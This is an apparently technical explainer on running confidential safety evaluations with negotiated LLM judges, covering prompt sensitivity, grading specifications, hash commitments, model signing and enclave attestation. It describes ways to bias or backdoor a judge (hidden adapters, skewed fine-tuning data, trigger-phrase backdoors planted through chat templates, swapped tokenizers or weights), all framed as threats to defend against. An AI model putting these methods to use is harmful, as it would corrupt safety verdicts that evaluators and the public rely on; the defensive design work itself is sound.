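*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how changes to a safety policy's wording and meaning affect verdicts on whether AI agents broke it. Across four small commercial judges, rewording the policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed, changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the judge was rerun. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71%, almost all in the expected direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, showed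 no extra changes under the equivalent rewrites, so a better model may reduce the problem.

Open-weight judges can react far more strongly to prompt changes. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had 17 of them grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. After they added three sentences telling the judge to be harsh, 14 of the models had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of those 14 awarded almost no marks. The sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly" on its own made two of three models stop awarding marks. Changing only the adjective in the instructions had a much smaller effect.

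On a second exam, the same three sentences made seven of the 17 models more accurate, because their normal prompts had been too generous. Reading a prompt is therefore a poor way to predict its effect. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that instructions to give partial credit liberally reduced the average error for every model family they tested, but their exam may have suited lenient grading.

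A judge can also fail to follow its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain the whole result. Even if two parties agree on a rubric, the judge may grade by a different standard, so they need to test the prompt and the model together.

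### Who should control each setting

The parties can record their decisions in a grading specification, a document that both sign before the test. It names the judge, sets the procedure and lists what may leave the enclave. Once both have signed, neither can change it alone.

| Control | Who should hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | The evaluator drafts it and both parties approve it | The evaluator knows the questions, but small changes in wording can decide the result |
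| Example gradings | Both parties, using questions that no longer need to be secret | The judge may copy the standard that the examples set |
| Fine-tuning data | Both parties inspect it, or there is none | Training can build in a bias that the prompt doesn't show |
| Adapters | Neither party alone | An adapter changes the judge's behaviour without changing its main weight files |
| Sampling settings | Both parties | Random variation gives a party that can rerun the judge a choice of scores |
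| Rule that turns the judge's text into a grade | Both parties, as a short program | Unclear replies can be numerous enough to cross the threshold |
| Calibration set | Experts from both sides, or a neutral group | Whoever sets the human grades also sets the correction |

Example gradings are sample answers included in the judge's prompt with their correct grades. The parties should ask who graded them. In some of their tests, Habibullah and colleagues used examples graded by their best closed model. Such examples can pass the grading model's habits on to the judge. If the owner's model graded the examples, an apparently neutral judge may be applying the owner's standard.

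An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to change how a model behaves. If a party adds one, the original weight files stay the same and their hash still matches, so the specification has to name the adapter or state that there isn't one.

Sampling settings include how much randomness the judge uses when producing text and how long its reply may be. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges and measured how often each agreed with itself. When DeepSeek V4 Pro saw an identical prompt twice, it gave the same rating from 1 to 5 only 74% of the time. The parties should fix the number of runs per answer beforehand, and use a majority vote if there are several. They also need a generous length limit, because a tight one could cut off the verdict if the judge explains itself first.

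JudgeSense also gives some support for asking a judge for a pass or fail instead of a rating. After allowing for normal variation between runs, rewording the prompt reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 18.1 points on ratings of a summary's coherence and by 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions about facts. Part of that difference may come from what was being judged, since coherence remained the least stable task even when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories.

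The rule that turns the judge's text into a grade can change the score. In Zhang's experiment, the program that collected the verdicts could not read 4.6% of the judge's replies. On 400 answers that would be about 18, and counting them all as passes instead of fails would raise the score by about 4.5 points. A judge can also contradict itself. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations behind zero marks in two runs and found that 20% and 43% listed work that deserved partial credit. A program that reads only the mark would miss this, so the specification should say which part of the reply counts and when the judge has to try again.

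The party that drafts the prompt should use separate practice answers and shouldn't see the calibration grades until the prompt is final. Otherwise the measured error rates would be too low.

Joint approval may not give the evaluator an equal say. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. If the company and the evaluator can't agree on a prompt, they could run one draft from each side and report both scores. This would take another 400 grades, and they would need to decide in advance what happens if only one score reaches 40%.

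### Three ways to handle fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a judge both more accurate and harder to influence through its prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained adapters for five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples from their two exams. Each model then did at least as well as a human grader on both exams. Harsh instructions shifted the untrained models' average error by up to 20 points, but shifted the trained models' average error by at most 0.32. After fine-tuning, control over the training data may therefore matter more than control over the prompt.

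| Arrangement | What the parties can check | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Both can download and test the same public model | How its maker trained it, and whether it will grade these secret answers well |
| One party trains the judge on data that the other inspects | The other party can read every example and try to repeat the training | Whether the finished weights came only from that data, unless the repeat gives the same weights |
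| The enclave trains the judge on secret data with an agreed recipe | Both can check that the agreed training program ran | Whether the secret examples were fair |

In the second arrangement, a party could bias the judge without including any wrong grades. If every borderline example is a fail, the judge will probably learn to fail borderline answers. The inspecting party should therefore check for missing examples as well as wrong grades. Repeating the training is a useful check, but small differences in how processors round numbers can produce slightly different weights even if nobody cheated.

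Training the judge inside the enclave protects the data, but secret examples could still teach it to give false verdicts when the input contains a hidden phrase, even if the enclave follows the agreed recipe exactly. An evaluator could train its own judge to do the same.

The parties should first see whether a good prompt is enough without fine-tuning. If it isn't, they could fine-tune the judge on old questions that both can read. An adapter that Habibullah and colleagues trained on one of two exams also improved grading on the other, so the training questions may not have to match the secret ones closely. Secret training data should be the last resort, because it leaves the other party with the least to inspect.

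### When the rubric is secret

The owner of a model will want to read the rubric used to score it, but a rubric for hazardous laboratory work may contain the answers. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, notes that auditors may not want to share all their criteria with AI companies. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and model version, but also advises them to withhold dangerous material and to give trusted bodies and developers more detail than the public.

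The evaluator could commit to the rubric by giving the owner a hash of it before the test. An auditor could later confirm that the rubric in the enclave matched the hash. This prevents the evaluator from making the rubric stricter or more lenient after learning something about the tested model. But as with a secret judge, the hash doesn't show that the rubric is fair.

The evaluator could instead show the rubric with the answers removed. The owner would see "Pass an answer if it gives at least two of the three steps" but not the steps themselves. This settles the rules on partial credit, refusals and missing steps, which cause many of the disputes. The evaluator could still affect the score through the hidden part. If one of the three steps were "label the tubes", an answer could pass by giving that step and only one that requires real expertise.

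To limit this, an agreed program in the enclave could check the hidden part against published rules. Ordinary code could confirm that every reference answer has three to five steps and stays under a maximum length. A language model could check that each step is necessary and that the text doesn't instruct the judge or mention any company. The program would tell the owner only whether the whole rubric had passed. The checking model could make mistakes, so the parties would have to measure its error rates, as they do for the judge. For an important test, they could combine all three methods and let a neutral expert read a random sample of the hidden answers.

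### The auditor-in-a-box prototype

*Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing*, published in July 2026, describes a working prototype of a similar check. An open-weight model in an enclave examines private data according to a plan that two parties have signed. The prototype is mainly for monitoring, such as letting an AI company look for misuse in a customer's chats without reading them. A related workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, explains that both sides must sign again to change the scope of the monitoring.

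A plan is an ordered list of steps, grouped into an input, a query and an output stage. Some steps are short Python programs, whose exact text both parties sign. Others send a named open model a task and a "constitution", a set of rules that the step must satisfy. In the worked example, a fictional company called OpenBrain may ask only what percentage of a user's chats are about work and what percentage are personal.

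1. The user submits her chats and OpenBrain submits the prompt it wants to use.
2. The model, Gemma 4 31B in the example, compares the prompt with the published rules and returns VALID or INVALID. An invalid prompt never runs.
3. If the prompt is valid, the model applies it to the chats.
4. A program searches the result for personal information and applies a minimum group size of three. The model then checks the result against the rules again.
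5. OpenBrain receives the totals.

JudgeSense tested Gemma 4 31B, which gave the same yes-or-no verdict 98.0% of the time when the prompt was reworded and 99.2% of the time when it stayed the same. For ratings from 1 to 5, the figures were 84.8% and 95.8%. This suggests that a VALID or INVALID check suits the model better than a score would, although the study didn't test it on monitoring rules.

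The prototype keeps a log that users can add to but not edit. It records the plan's creation, the signatures, the submission of data, the verdict at each stage and any appeals, but not the raw data or queries.

If the model flags something by mistake, the affected party has a limited time to appeal. It can make a minimal change to the data, such as fixing a typo, and have the model check again. It can also propose another question whose answer would clear up the mistake, such as whether an apparent reference to a public figure is really the name of an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under prompts that the parties have signed. A public ledger records successful appeals, each with a summary of a few words, and rejected ones, so others can see if a party keeps trying small changes until one works.

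The author expects this procedure to resolve almost any dispute, because a party flagged by mistake should have evidence to prove it. This is probably too optimistic for an exam. The owner can't be allowed to edit its model's answers after the test, and it can't see the answers or grades it would need to appeal, so an auditor would have to appeal on its behalf. Letting only one side appeal would also bias the score. If the judge passed 165 answers, 10 of them wrongly, and wrongly failed another 10, the owner could appeal only the wrong passes and bring the total down to 155. A fairer procedure would let both sides appeal, or have neutral experts regrade a random sample of passes and fails.

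The author acknowledges that the prototype isn't secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties in the demonstration and see all the data. Plans and data may disappear when the enclave restarts, the interface isn't ready for real users, and no determined opponent has tried to break the system. The design also assumes that the hardware is secure and the model is competent. Even a competent model may lack information it needs to answer a question.

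A reader commenting on the post says an open model is easier to study and exploit, and suggests a closed judge or a majority vote of five models from companies in five countries. The reader also objects to each party submitting its own data, because a party could tamper with the data first. Similarly, in an evaluation, an owner could upload a safer model than the one it plans to release.

### An order of events that prevents late changes

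In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and dataset first, and only then do the auditor and the model's provider load their encrypted files into a new enclave. A test with a negotiated judge needs a few more steps:

1. The owner commits to its final weights, and the evaluator commits to its questions, reference answers and any secret part of the rubric.
2. The parties agree on the judge, the prompt and the other settings, using practice answers that won't count.
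3. Both sign the grading specification. It states whether the threshold applies to the raw or the corrected score.
4. They upload their files to the enclave, which checks them against the commitments.
5. The tested model writes all 400 answers, and the enclave seals them.
6. The enclave selects a random sample for human experts, who grade it without seeing the judge's verdicts.
7. The judge grades every answer the agreed number of times, and a program calculates the score.
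8. The parties have a fixed period for appeals. The enclave then releases the final score and shuts down.

Because the owner commits first, it can't tune its model to the final prompt. It can still refuse to sign, but it can't then substitute a different model and call it the same test. If the enclave crashes, the parties should restart it with the same settings and record the restart, because a party that could restart the test freely could repeat it until it got a favourable score.

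This order leaves little time for negotiation if the owner commits shortly before release. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, although at least 20 are often necessary according to an industry standard. The parties could save time by approving several prompts months in advance and drawing one at random after the owner commits. They would have to measure the judge's error rates with each prompt, given how much results differed between equivalent prompts in Zhang's experiment.

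### Replacing a judge

The parties may need a new judge if someone publishes a way to fool the old one, or if newer models write answers that the old one can't follow. Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Zhang's three judge models classed an average of 14.2%, 8.6% and 7.9% of responses as harmful, but their prompts also differed, so the models alone may not explain the gap. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that even reordering a rubric creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own validation.

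The best way to compare scores after replacing the judge is to have the new judge regrade the old answers. Suppose last year's model scored 36% with the old judge and this year's model scores 41% with the new one. If the new judge gives last year's answers 40%, then by the new judge's grading only one of the five points reflects a difference between the models' answers. The parties can report both scores for last year's model and use only the new judge's scores for the comparison.

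This requires someone to keep the old answers, which are secret. The enclave in the auditor-in-a-box design could store them by encrypting them with a key that only the same software on the same chip can recover. But if the judge is part of that software, replacing it would leave the parties unable to decrypt the old answers. They would need to agree before the first test on a way to transfer the key.

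If the old answers are gone, the parties can compare corrected scores, provided human experts used the same rubric to calibrate both judges, but the comparison will be less precise. If each corrected score has a margin of 6 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points. A smaller change from one year to the next could be due to chance.

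The grading specification should name a replacement judge, or a method for choosing one, before anyone knows the scores. It should also say which reasons justify a switch, because an owner that dislikes its model's score is likely to find faults in the judge that it would have overlooked if the score had been slightly better. If the judge fails partway through a test, the replacement should regrade all 400 answers, so that the score doesn't depend on which ones the first judge had already graded.

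## Identifying a judge by its hashes

A model's name is too vague for a grading specification. Several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta, which makes them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in the foundation's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name can hide a malicious model. Two parties that want to specify an exact judge therefore need its hashes.

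### Hashing a large model

SHA-256 is a common choice of hash function. It turns a file of any size into a value of 32 bytes. Because a judge's weights can fill many gigabytes, software can divide the work:

1. It cuts the weight files into blocks, for example of 1 gigabyte each.
2. It hashes every block. Several processor cores can do this at the same time.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
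4. It repeats the pairing until only one hash remains, the root hash.

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. If someone changes a single weight, every hash from its block up to and including the root changes, so the parties only have to compare the 32-byte root hash.

A judge with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 one-gigabyte blocks. Hashing them in pairs reduces the 140 block hashes to 70, 35, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, with any odd hash moving up unpaired. To check one block against the root, a party needs at most eight other hashes, or 256 bytes, and doesn't have to read the other 139 blocks.

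One core of a 2023 Intel processor needs 2.05 cycles per byte for SHA-256, according to eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026). At 3 billion cycles per second, the whole judge would take

140 × 10⁹ × 2.05 / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 96 seconds

A 16-core AMD server hashed about 25.9 billion bytes per second in *openssl_dp-st*, a user-uploaded benchmark result. Hashing the judge's files at that speed would take 5.4 seconds, and reading them from storage at 5 gigabytes per second would take another 28 seconds. That is fast enough for the parties to check the hash before every test.

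The open-source tool in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* keeps a plain list of hashes, one for each file or block, instead of a full tree. The parties can hash that list to get a single value. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes how Linux can build a tree for a file, make the file read-only and check everything it later reads from the file against the tree. This would also catch changes made to the judge's weights between the first check and loading.

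Both parties have to use the same hash function, block size and file order, or they will get different hashes for identical weights. They also have to agree on which files to leave out. Sigstore's tool skips a few housekeeping files by default and lets users exclude others, such as a README. A party that got an important file excluded could later change that file without changing the hash.

### Why nobody can forge a match

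There are more possible files than SHA-256 values, so some different files must share a hash. Finding one is the difficulty. NIST's *Hash Functions*, from the US standards agency, rates how hard it is to find a second file that matches a given one. For SHA-256, the strength in bits is 256 minus the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks. A 140-gigabyte file has 1.12 × 10¹² bits, which gives

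256 − log₂(1.12 × 10¹² / 512) ≈ 225 bits

An attacker would need about 2²²⁵ attempts. A billion computers that each tried a trillion files per second would take roughly 10³⁹ years.

The task is easier for a party that creates both files. A model owner could try to build a fair judge and a biased one with the same hash, let the evaluator test the fair one, and load the biased one for the actual evaluation. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against this attack, so the same billion computers would need about 11 billion years. With the older SHA-1, which NIST rates below 80 bits, they would need no more than about 20 minutes. The grading specification should therefore name the hash function. The SHA-256 estimates assume nobody discovers a serious flaw in it.

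### What else belongs in the judge manifest

Two parties with the same weight hash have the same weight files, but they can still run different judges, because each of the other items in the table could change the score. The judge manifest therefore covers everything else that affects the grades.

| Item | What it does | A change that the weight hash would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store what the judge learned in training | None, if the hash covers every weight file |
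| Adapters | Modify the judge's behaviour with extra weights | Add an adapter trained on unusually strict gradings |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers that the judge reads | Swap the numbers for "before" and "after", so that the judge misreads the order of a procedure |
| Chat template | Arranges the prompt and the answer in the format the judge expects | Add a line that tells the judge to fail incomplete answers |
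| Number format | Sets how precisely the computer handles the weights | Round 16-bit weights to 4 bits as they load |
| Inference software | Runs the judge | Use a version that cuts off long inputs, so that the judge misses the last step of an answer |
| Judge prompt | Gives the judge its instructions and rubric | Allow one missing step instead of none |
| Sampling settings | Control the randomness and length of replies | Lower the length limit, so that the judge stops before it reaches a verdict |
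| Grade-reading rule | Turns each reply into a pass or a fail | Count unreadable replies as passes instead of fails |

The chat template, a small program that usually comes with the model, is easy to overlook. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor without changing the weights. The attacker adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, and those lines change what the model reads when a trigger phrase appears. A dishonest evaluator could use such a template, instead of training, to make the judge lenient whenever a secret phrase appears in the reference answers. This backdoor is easier to catch than one in the weights because both parties can read the template line by line.

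A file's hash covers the template only if the file contains it. The attack uses GGUF, a popular format that packs the weights and the template into one file. Changing the template changes the hash of that file, but not a hash of the weights alone. The specification should therefore list exactly what each hash covers.

To complete the manifest, the parties can save each item as a file, hash every file, and then hash the list of hashes. This gives one 32-byte manifest hash for the whole judge. They should also keep the list, because it shows which item changed if the manifest hash doesn't match. OpenSSF's signing tool handles a model as a collection of files in a folder, so the parties could put the judge prompt, the settings and the grade-reading program in the same folder as the weights and sign them together. For the inference software, they can also rely on the enclave's measurement.

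A hash doesn't show how much an item has changed. An extra space in the judge prompt and a reversed rubric would both produce a new hash that looks nothing like the old one. If the hashes differ, someone has to compare the files to see what changed.

### Compressed copies

People often compress open-weight models by rounding their weights so that the models fit on cheaper hardware. At four bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter judge shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The compressed copy has a different hash because its files are different, even if it has the same name and grades most answers the same way. Converting the weights to another file format also changes the hash, even if their values stay the same.

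*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that whoever compresses or fine-tunes a model sign the new copy separately. Two parties choosing a judge have another reason to treat the copies as different models. If they measure sensitivity and specificity on the 16-bit copy but load the 4-bit copy into the enclave, they may correct the score with the wrong error rates. They should calibrate the copy whose hash is in the specification.

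Judges with identical manifests can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, because processors may add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. The parties should therefore calibrate the judge on the type of processor that will run it during grading.

### Committing to a secret judge

A party that keeps its judge secret can't show the judge's manifest to the other side, but it can commit to the judge with a hash, as it can with a secret rubric.

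A plain hash of privately trained weights reveals very little, since nobody can reverse it or guess 140 gigabytes of numbers. But if the evaluator's secret judge is one of 20 public models and the evaluator hands over its weight hash, the owner could download all 20, hash each one and see which matches. The owner could then practise against that judge, as it could with any open one.

To prevent this, the evaluator adds a random 32-byte value r, like the random string in the draw among judges, and hands over

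c = H(r, m)

where H is SHA-256, m is the judge's manifest hash and r has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Both parties write c into the grading specification.
2. The evaluator encrypts the judge and r and uploads them to the enclave.
3. A program that both parties have read calculates m from the uploaded files and then H(r, m). If the result isn't c, the test stops.

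The owner learns only that the values matched. To substitute another judge, the evaluator would have to find a different r and m that produce the same c, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

If the parties use the same c next year, the owner also knows that the same judge graded both tests. If the evaluator picks a new r, then c changes even if the judge stays the same, and the owner can't tell whether the scores are comparable. The specification should contain only one commitment for each test. Otherwise an evaluator could commit to ten judges and use whichever one gave the score it wanted.

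A commitment proves that the judge stayed the same but not that it is fair, so the owner still needs evidence of its error rates.

### What a maker's signature adds

A hash alone lets two parties check that they have the same file, but not where it came from. If both download the judge from the same impostor, their hashes will match. The maker can solve this problem by signing the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the corresponding public key, provided they know that the key belongs to the maker.

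OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) described the format, a standard that any tool can implement. One signature file can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The file is separate from the model, so the maker doesn't have to repackage anything. Version 1.1 of the software came out around October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon.

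Sigstore's *model_signing* verifies a model by checking the signature, hashing the local files again and comparing the results with the signed list. A thief who stole the maker's private key could still sign a fake, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends certificates that are tied to the signer's identity and last only long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signature, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

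NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle to sign models when users upload them and to check the signatures on Kaggle's servers. But Maruseac still lists wider adoption among the work to be done, so the judge that two parties want may have no signature. They could then ask its maker to confirm the hash directly.

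A valid signature doesn't show that the maker trained the judge well or honestly. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the maker signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights between training and publication, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Neither signature would reveal tampering that happened before the first one. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a saved copy of the model, from which training then resumed.

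Signatures can also cover claims about a model, such as its score on a benchmark or the fact that it is a compressed copy of another. An auditor could sign a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity and tie them to the hash of the exact copy tested. The parties would still have to decide whether to trust the auditor. The current OpenSSF format holds only one statement per file, but the group plans to combine several in version 2. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. A party could hide an unfavourable error rate this way.

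A signature on a judge's files can't show that those files produced a particular grade. In an Internet-Draft, which is not a standard, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records from a model's training data to each of its outputs. According to the draft, no system in production signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. In a confidential evaluation, the enclave's attestation has to connect the judge to its grades.

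## How an enclave proves which judge graded the answers

The manifest hash in the grading specification identifies the judge the parties agreed on. Attestation can connect that hash to the score, but only if the software in the enclave checks the judge's files against the hash, grades with those files alone, and signs the result with a key that nobody outside the enclave has.

### From source code to signed score

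The procedure has nine steps:

1. Both parties build the enclave's software image from the same source code and confirm that they get identical files.
2. One party launches the image, and the hardware measures it as it loads.
3. The program in the enclave creates a key pair. It gives out the public key, and the private key never leaves the enclave's memory.
4. Each party sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware then signs a statement that binds together the measurement, the public key and the random numbers.
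5. The graphics processor (GPU), which runs the models, produces its own signed statement about its firmware and settings.
6. Each party checks both statements for itself. Only then does it send the key that decrypts its files, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
7. A loader, which is part of the measured image, hashes the judge's files and compares the result with the grading specification.
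8. The tested model answers the questions, and the judge grades the answers.
9. The program puts the score and the judge's manifest hash in a result record, signs it with the private key, releases it and shuts down.

Step 1 needs a reproducible build, which produces the same files every time. Ordinary builds often don't, for example because the build software inserts the date. Yin, Wang and Miller, the original contributors to the open-source enclave platform dstack, say its operating system is reproducible, so anyone can verify the image's hash. The parties have to rebuild much more than the grading program. In Trask and colleagues' set-up, the enclave starts with a BIOS, drivers, an operating system and a container that holds PySyft.

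The statement in step 4 includes the public key because the enclave's host could otherwise show the evaluator a genuine statement from an honest enclave, substitute its own public key, and decrypt everything the evaluator sent. The random numbers prevent the host from reusing an old statement from an enclave that has since shut down. On Intel's and AMD's current systems, the program can add only 64 bytes to the signed statement, so it adds a hash of the key and the random numbers.

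Besides comparing measurements, a party that checks the statement has to confirm that the chip's manufacturer hasn't revoked the signing key and that debug mode, which lets the host look inside the enclave, is off. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that the library that verifies dstack's attestations didn't check for revocation and checked for debug mode incompletely. A party relying on that version could have accepted an enclave that it should have rejected.

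The GPU needs its own check because it is a separate chip with its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to include it. If the GPU supports enclaves, it encrypts data on the way in and out and switches off debugging and performance counters that could reveal secrets. If it doesn't, the parties can treat it as an extension of the processor's enclave. An H100 setup usually has two enclaves, and the processor decrypts the weights in its own enclave, then encrypts them again for the GPU's. The security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s, and the main steps worked as expected.

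Each party can send its decryption key by hand or leave it with a key management service, which releases it automatically to any enclave whose attestation matches a set policy. Using the service is convenient if the enclave crashes, but it also lets the host restart the test without asking anyone. The service should therefore release each key only once unless both parties approve another run.

### Files that the launch measurement misses

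The measurement in step 2 covers the software image but not files that the software loads later, which usually include the judge's weights. Two enclaves with the same measurement could therefore run different judges, and a party that checked only the measurement wouldn't notice.

Both parties need to read the image, so it can't contain the weights of a secret judge. Including the weights would also increase the memory the enclave needs. In the prototype from *Attestable Audits*, the enclave has no permanent storage and keeps its files in memory, so it can need memory several times the size of the image. The prototype therefore copies the model in after launch, which takes up to two minutes.

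The parties can connect the later files to the attestation in three ways.

| Method | What happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required hash in the measured code | The loader calculates the judge's manifest hash and stops if it differs from the one in the code | The launch measurement is enough to identify the judge | A new judge changes the measurement, so both parties have to approve a new image |
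| Read-only disk with a hash tree | The measured software knows the root hash and checks every block as it reads it | It catches changes at any time, even if the host controls the disk | It works only for files that the parties prepared as a disk beforehand |
| Register extended at run time | The loader adds each file's hash to a running value that the hardware signs | One image can serve many judges | It records a wrong judge but doesn't stop it from running |

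The register in the last row starts at zero. Each time the software loads an item, the hardware updates the register by the rule

new = H(old, item)

where H is a hash function and the item is usually a file's hash. If the loader adds the judge's settings and then its weights, the register holds H(H(0, settings), weights). Both parties can calculate this value in advance. If someone loads an adapter afterwards, the register becomes H(H(H(0, settings), weights), adapter). Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so it can't remove the adapter from the record without restarting the enclave. The order matters too, because loading the weights before the settings gives a different value.

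A hash tree adds little storage. Splitting the judge's 140 gigabytes into blocks of 4,096 bytes gives about 34 million blocks. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up about 1.1 gigabytes, and the higher levels of the tree add less than 1% to that.

If both parties have already chosen an open-weight judge, using a required hash is the simplest method, since anyone who reads the code can see which judge it accepts. If the parties draw a judge at random after the tested model has answered, they can list all the permitted hashes in the code and use the register to record which judge the loader picked. For a secret judge, the code would contain the evaluator's commitment instead of the manifest hash.

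The parties can also load an open judge before they release any secrets. They would then request a new attestation, check the judge's hash in the register, and send their keys only if the hash was correct. This way, they would discover a wrong judge before the secret questions are in the enclave.

### Recording everything that enters

A malicious, badly formed weight file might exploit a bug in the loader, take control of it and make it report the expected hash. The launch measurement would still match, because the attack would happen after launch.

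Huang, Kao and colleagues propose External-Input Attestation against this kind of attack in *EXIA* (2026). They point out that attacks that corrupt a program's memory begin with an input the user didn't intend. Their system therefore adds every input to a running measurement, in order, before the program receives it. A more privileged part of the enclave keeps the measurement, so a compromised program can't erase the evidence. The user separately calculates what the measurement should be and compares the two.

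The group built prototypes on AMD's SEV-SNP and on Penglai, an enclave system for the open RISC-V processor design. Training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters took 0.47% longer. Two small image-recognition networks, once trained, ran 0.53% to 18.30% slower, depending on the network and how many inputs it processed at once.

The current version works only if whoever checks the measurement knows all the inputs, so an enclave's users have to share their inputs with one another. The two parties in a confidential evaluation can't do that. They might be able to adapt the method by recording a commitment to each secret file instead of the file itself. Each party would confirm the commitments to its own files, and both could check the full list against the measurement. They wouldn't have to predict the tested model's answers, because those are produced inside the enclave. *EXIA* doesn't test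 this arrangement.

### A sample result record

The record below belongs to an invented run of the 400-question laboratory test. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grading specification | a41f…09 | Identifies the rules that both parties signed |
| Test and run number | Test 17, run 1 | Reveals repeated runs |
| Enclave measurement | 5be0…c2 | Identifies the software |
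| GPU statement | 91c7…4e | Identifies the GPU's attestation |
| Random numbers | 3d88…71 and e80b…5a | Show that the attestation was fresh |
| Tested model | Commitment 77d2…b6 | Ties the score to one set of weights |
| Questions and reference answers | Commitment c09a…13 | Ties the score to one test set |
| Judge | Manifest hash 2f6e…d8 | Identifies the judge, prompt and settings |
| Grades from this judge | 400 of 400 | Reveals missing grades or a second judge |
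| Passes | 142 | Gives the result |
| Raw and corrected score | 35.5% and 30.0% | Let readers apply the agreed threshold |
| Sealed grades | Commitment 0b5c…e7 | Lets an auditor check individual grades later |
| Signature | By the enclave's private key | Reveals changes to any field |

An outsider who has neither party's secrets can check the record as follows:

1. Build the image from its published source code and compare its measurement with the one in the record.
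2. Verify the hardware's signatures on the processor and GPU statements, and check for revoked keys and debug mode.
3. Confirm that the processor's statement covers the public key that verifies the record's signature.
4. Download the judge, calculate its manifest hash and compare it with the record.
5. Look up test 17 in a public log to see whether there were other runs.
6. Divide 142 by 400 to get the raw score, then correct it with the judge's published error rates.

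If the judge or its prompt is secret, an outsider can't recalculate the manifest hash, so an auditor with access to the secret files would have to do it. Part of the software may also be closed, as Google's was in the August 2026 pilot, and an outsider can't rebuild that part.

The signature has to cover the score as well as the files. *Attestable Audits* describes a final attestation that binds the result to the model and the test. But in the paper's listing, the command that creates the attestation includes only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the program publishes the result separately. A developer who copied the listing exactly would produce a valid attestation that the test had run, but anyone could attach a different score to it.

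The record identifies the weights that were tested, but customers might receive a different model. *Attestable Audits* addresses this with a separate protocol for a public service. When the service starts, an enclave downloads the earlier test's attestation and hashes the weights that the owner supplies. If the hash doesn't match the one in the attestation, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, each reply to a customer comes with a signed statement that links the reply to the model and its test result.

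### When another judge does the grading

A loader may check one set of files and run another. If it hashes the judge's weights on disk, then reads them again to load them into the GPU, a host that controls the disk can swap the files between the two reads. To prevent this, the loader should first copy the files into the enclave's memory, then hash and load that copy. The hash tree also works, because the software checks every block on every read.

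Someone could also change the judge after it has loaded. Many programs that run language models accept commands to add an adapter or load new weights, so the measured image should leave those commands out. Software that the enclave downloads by name can also change. Yin and colleagues' example configuration for dstack requests vLLM, which runs the model, under the tag "latest", which can refer to a different version from one week to the next. For a test, the parties should request it by hash. The platform can also require approval from several parties before anyone updates the software.

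The measured program might send each answer over the internet to a commercial model and record the grade it returns, rather than contain a judge itself. Attestation would then prove that the program sent the answers to a service, but not which model graded them. The evaluator's reference answers would also leave the enclave. The simplest remedy is to build the measured image so that the judge has no network connection. If the judge has to run on another machine, that machine needs its own enclave, and the first enclave should check the second enclave's attestation before sending anything.

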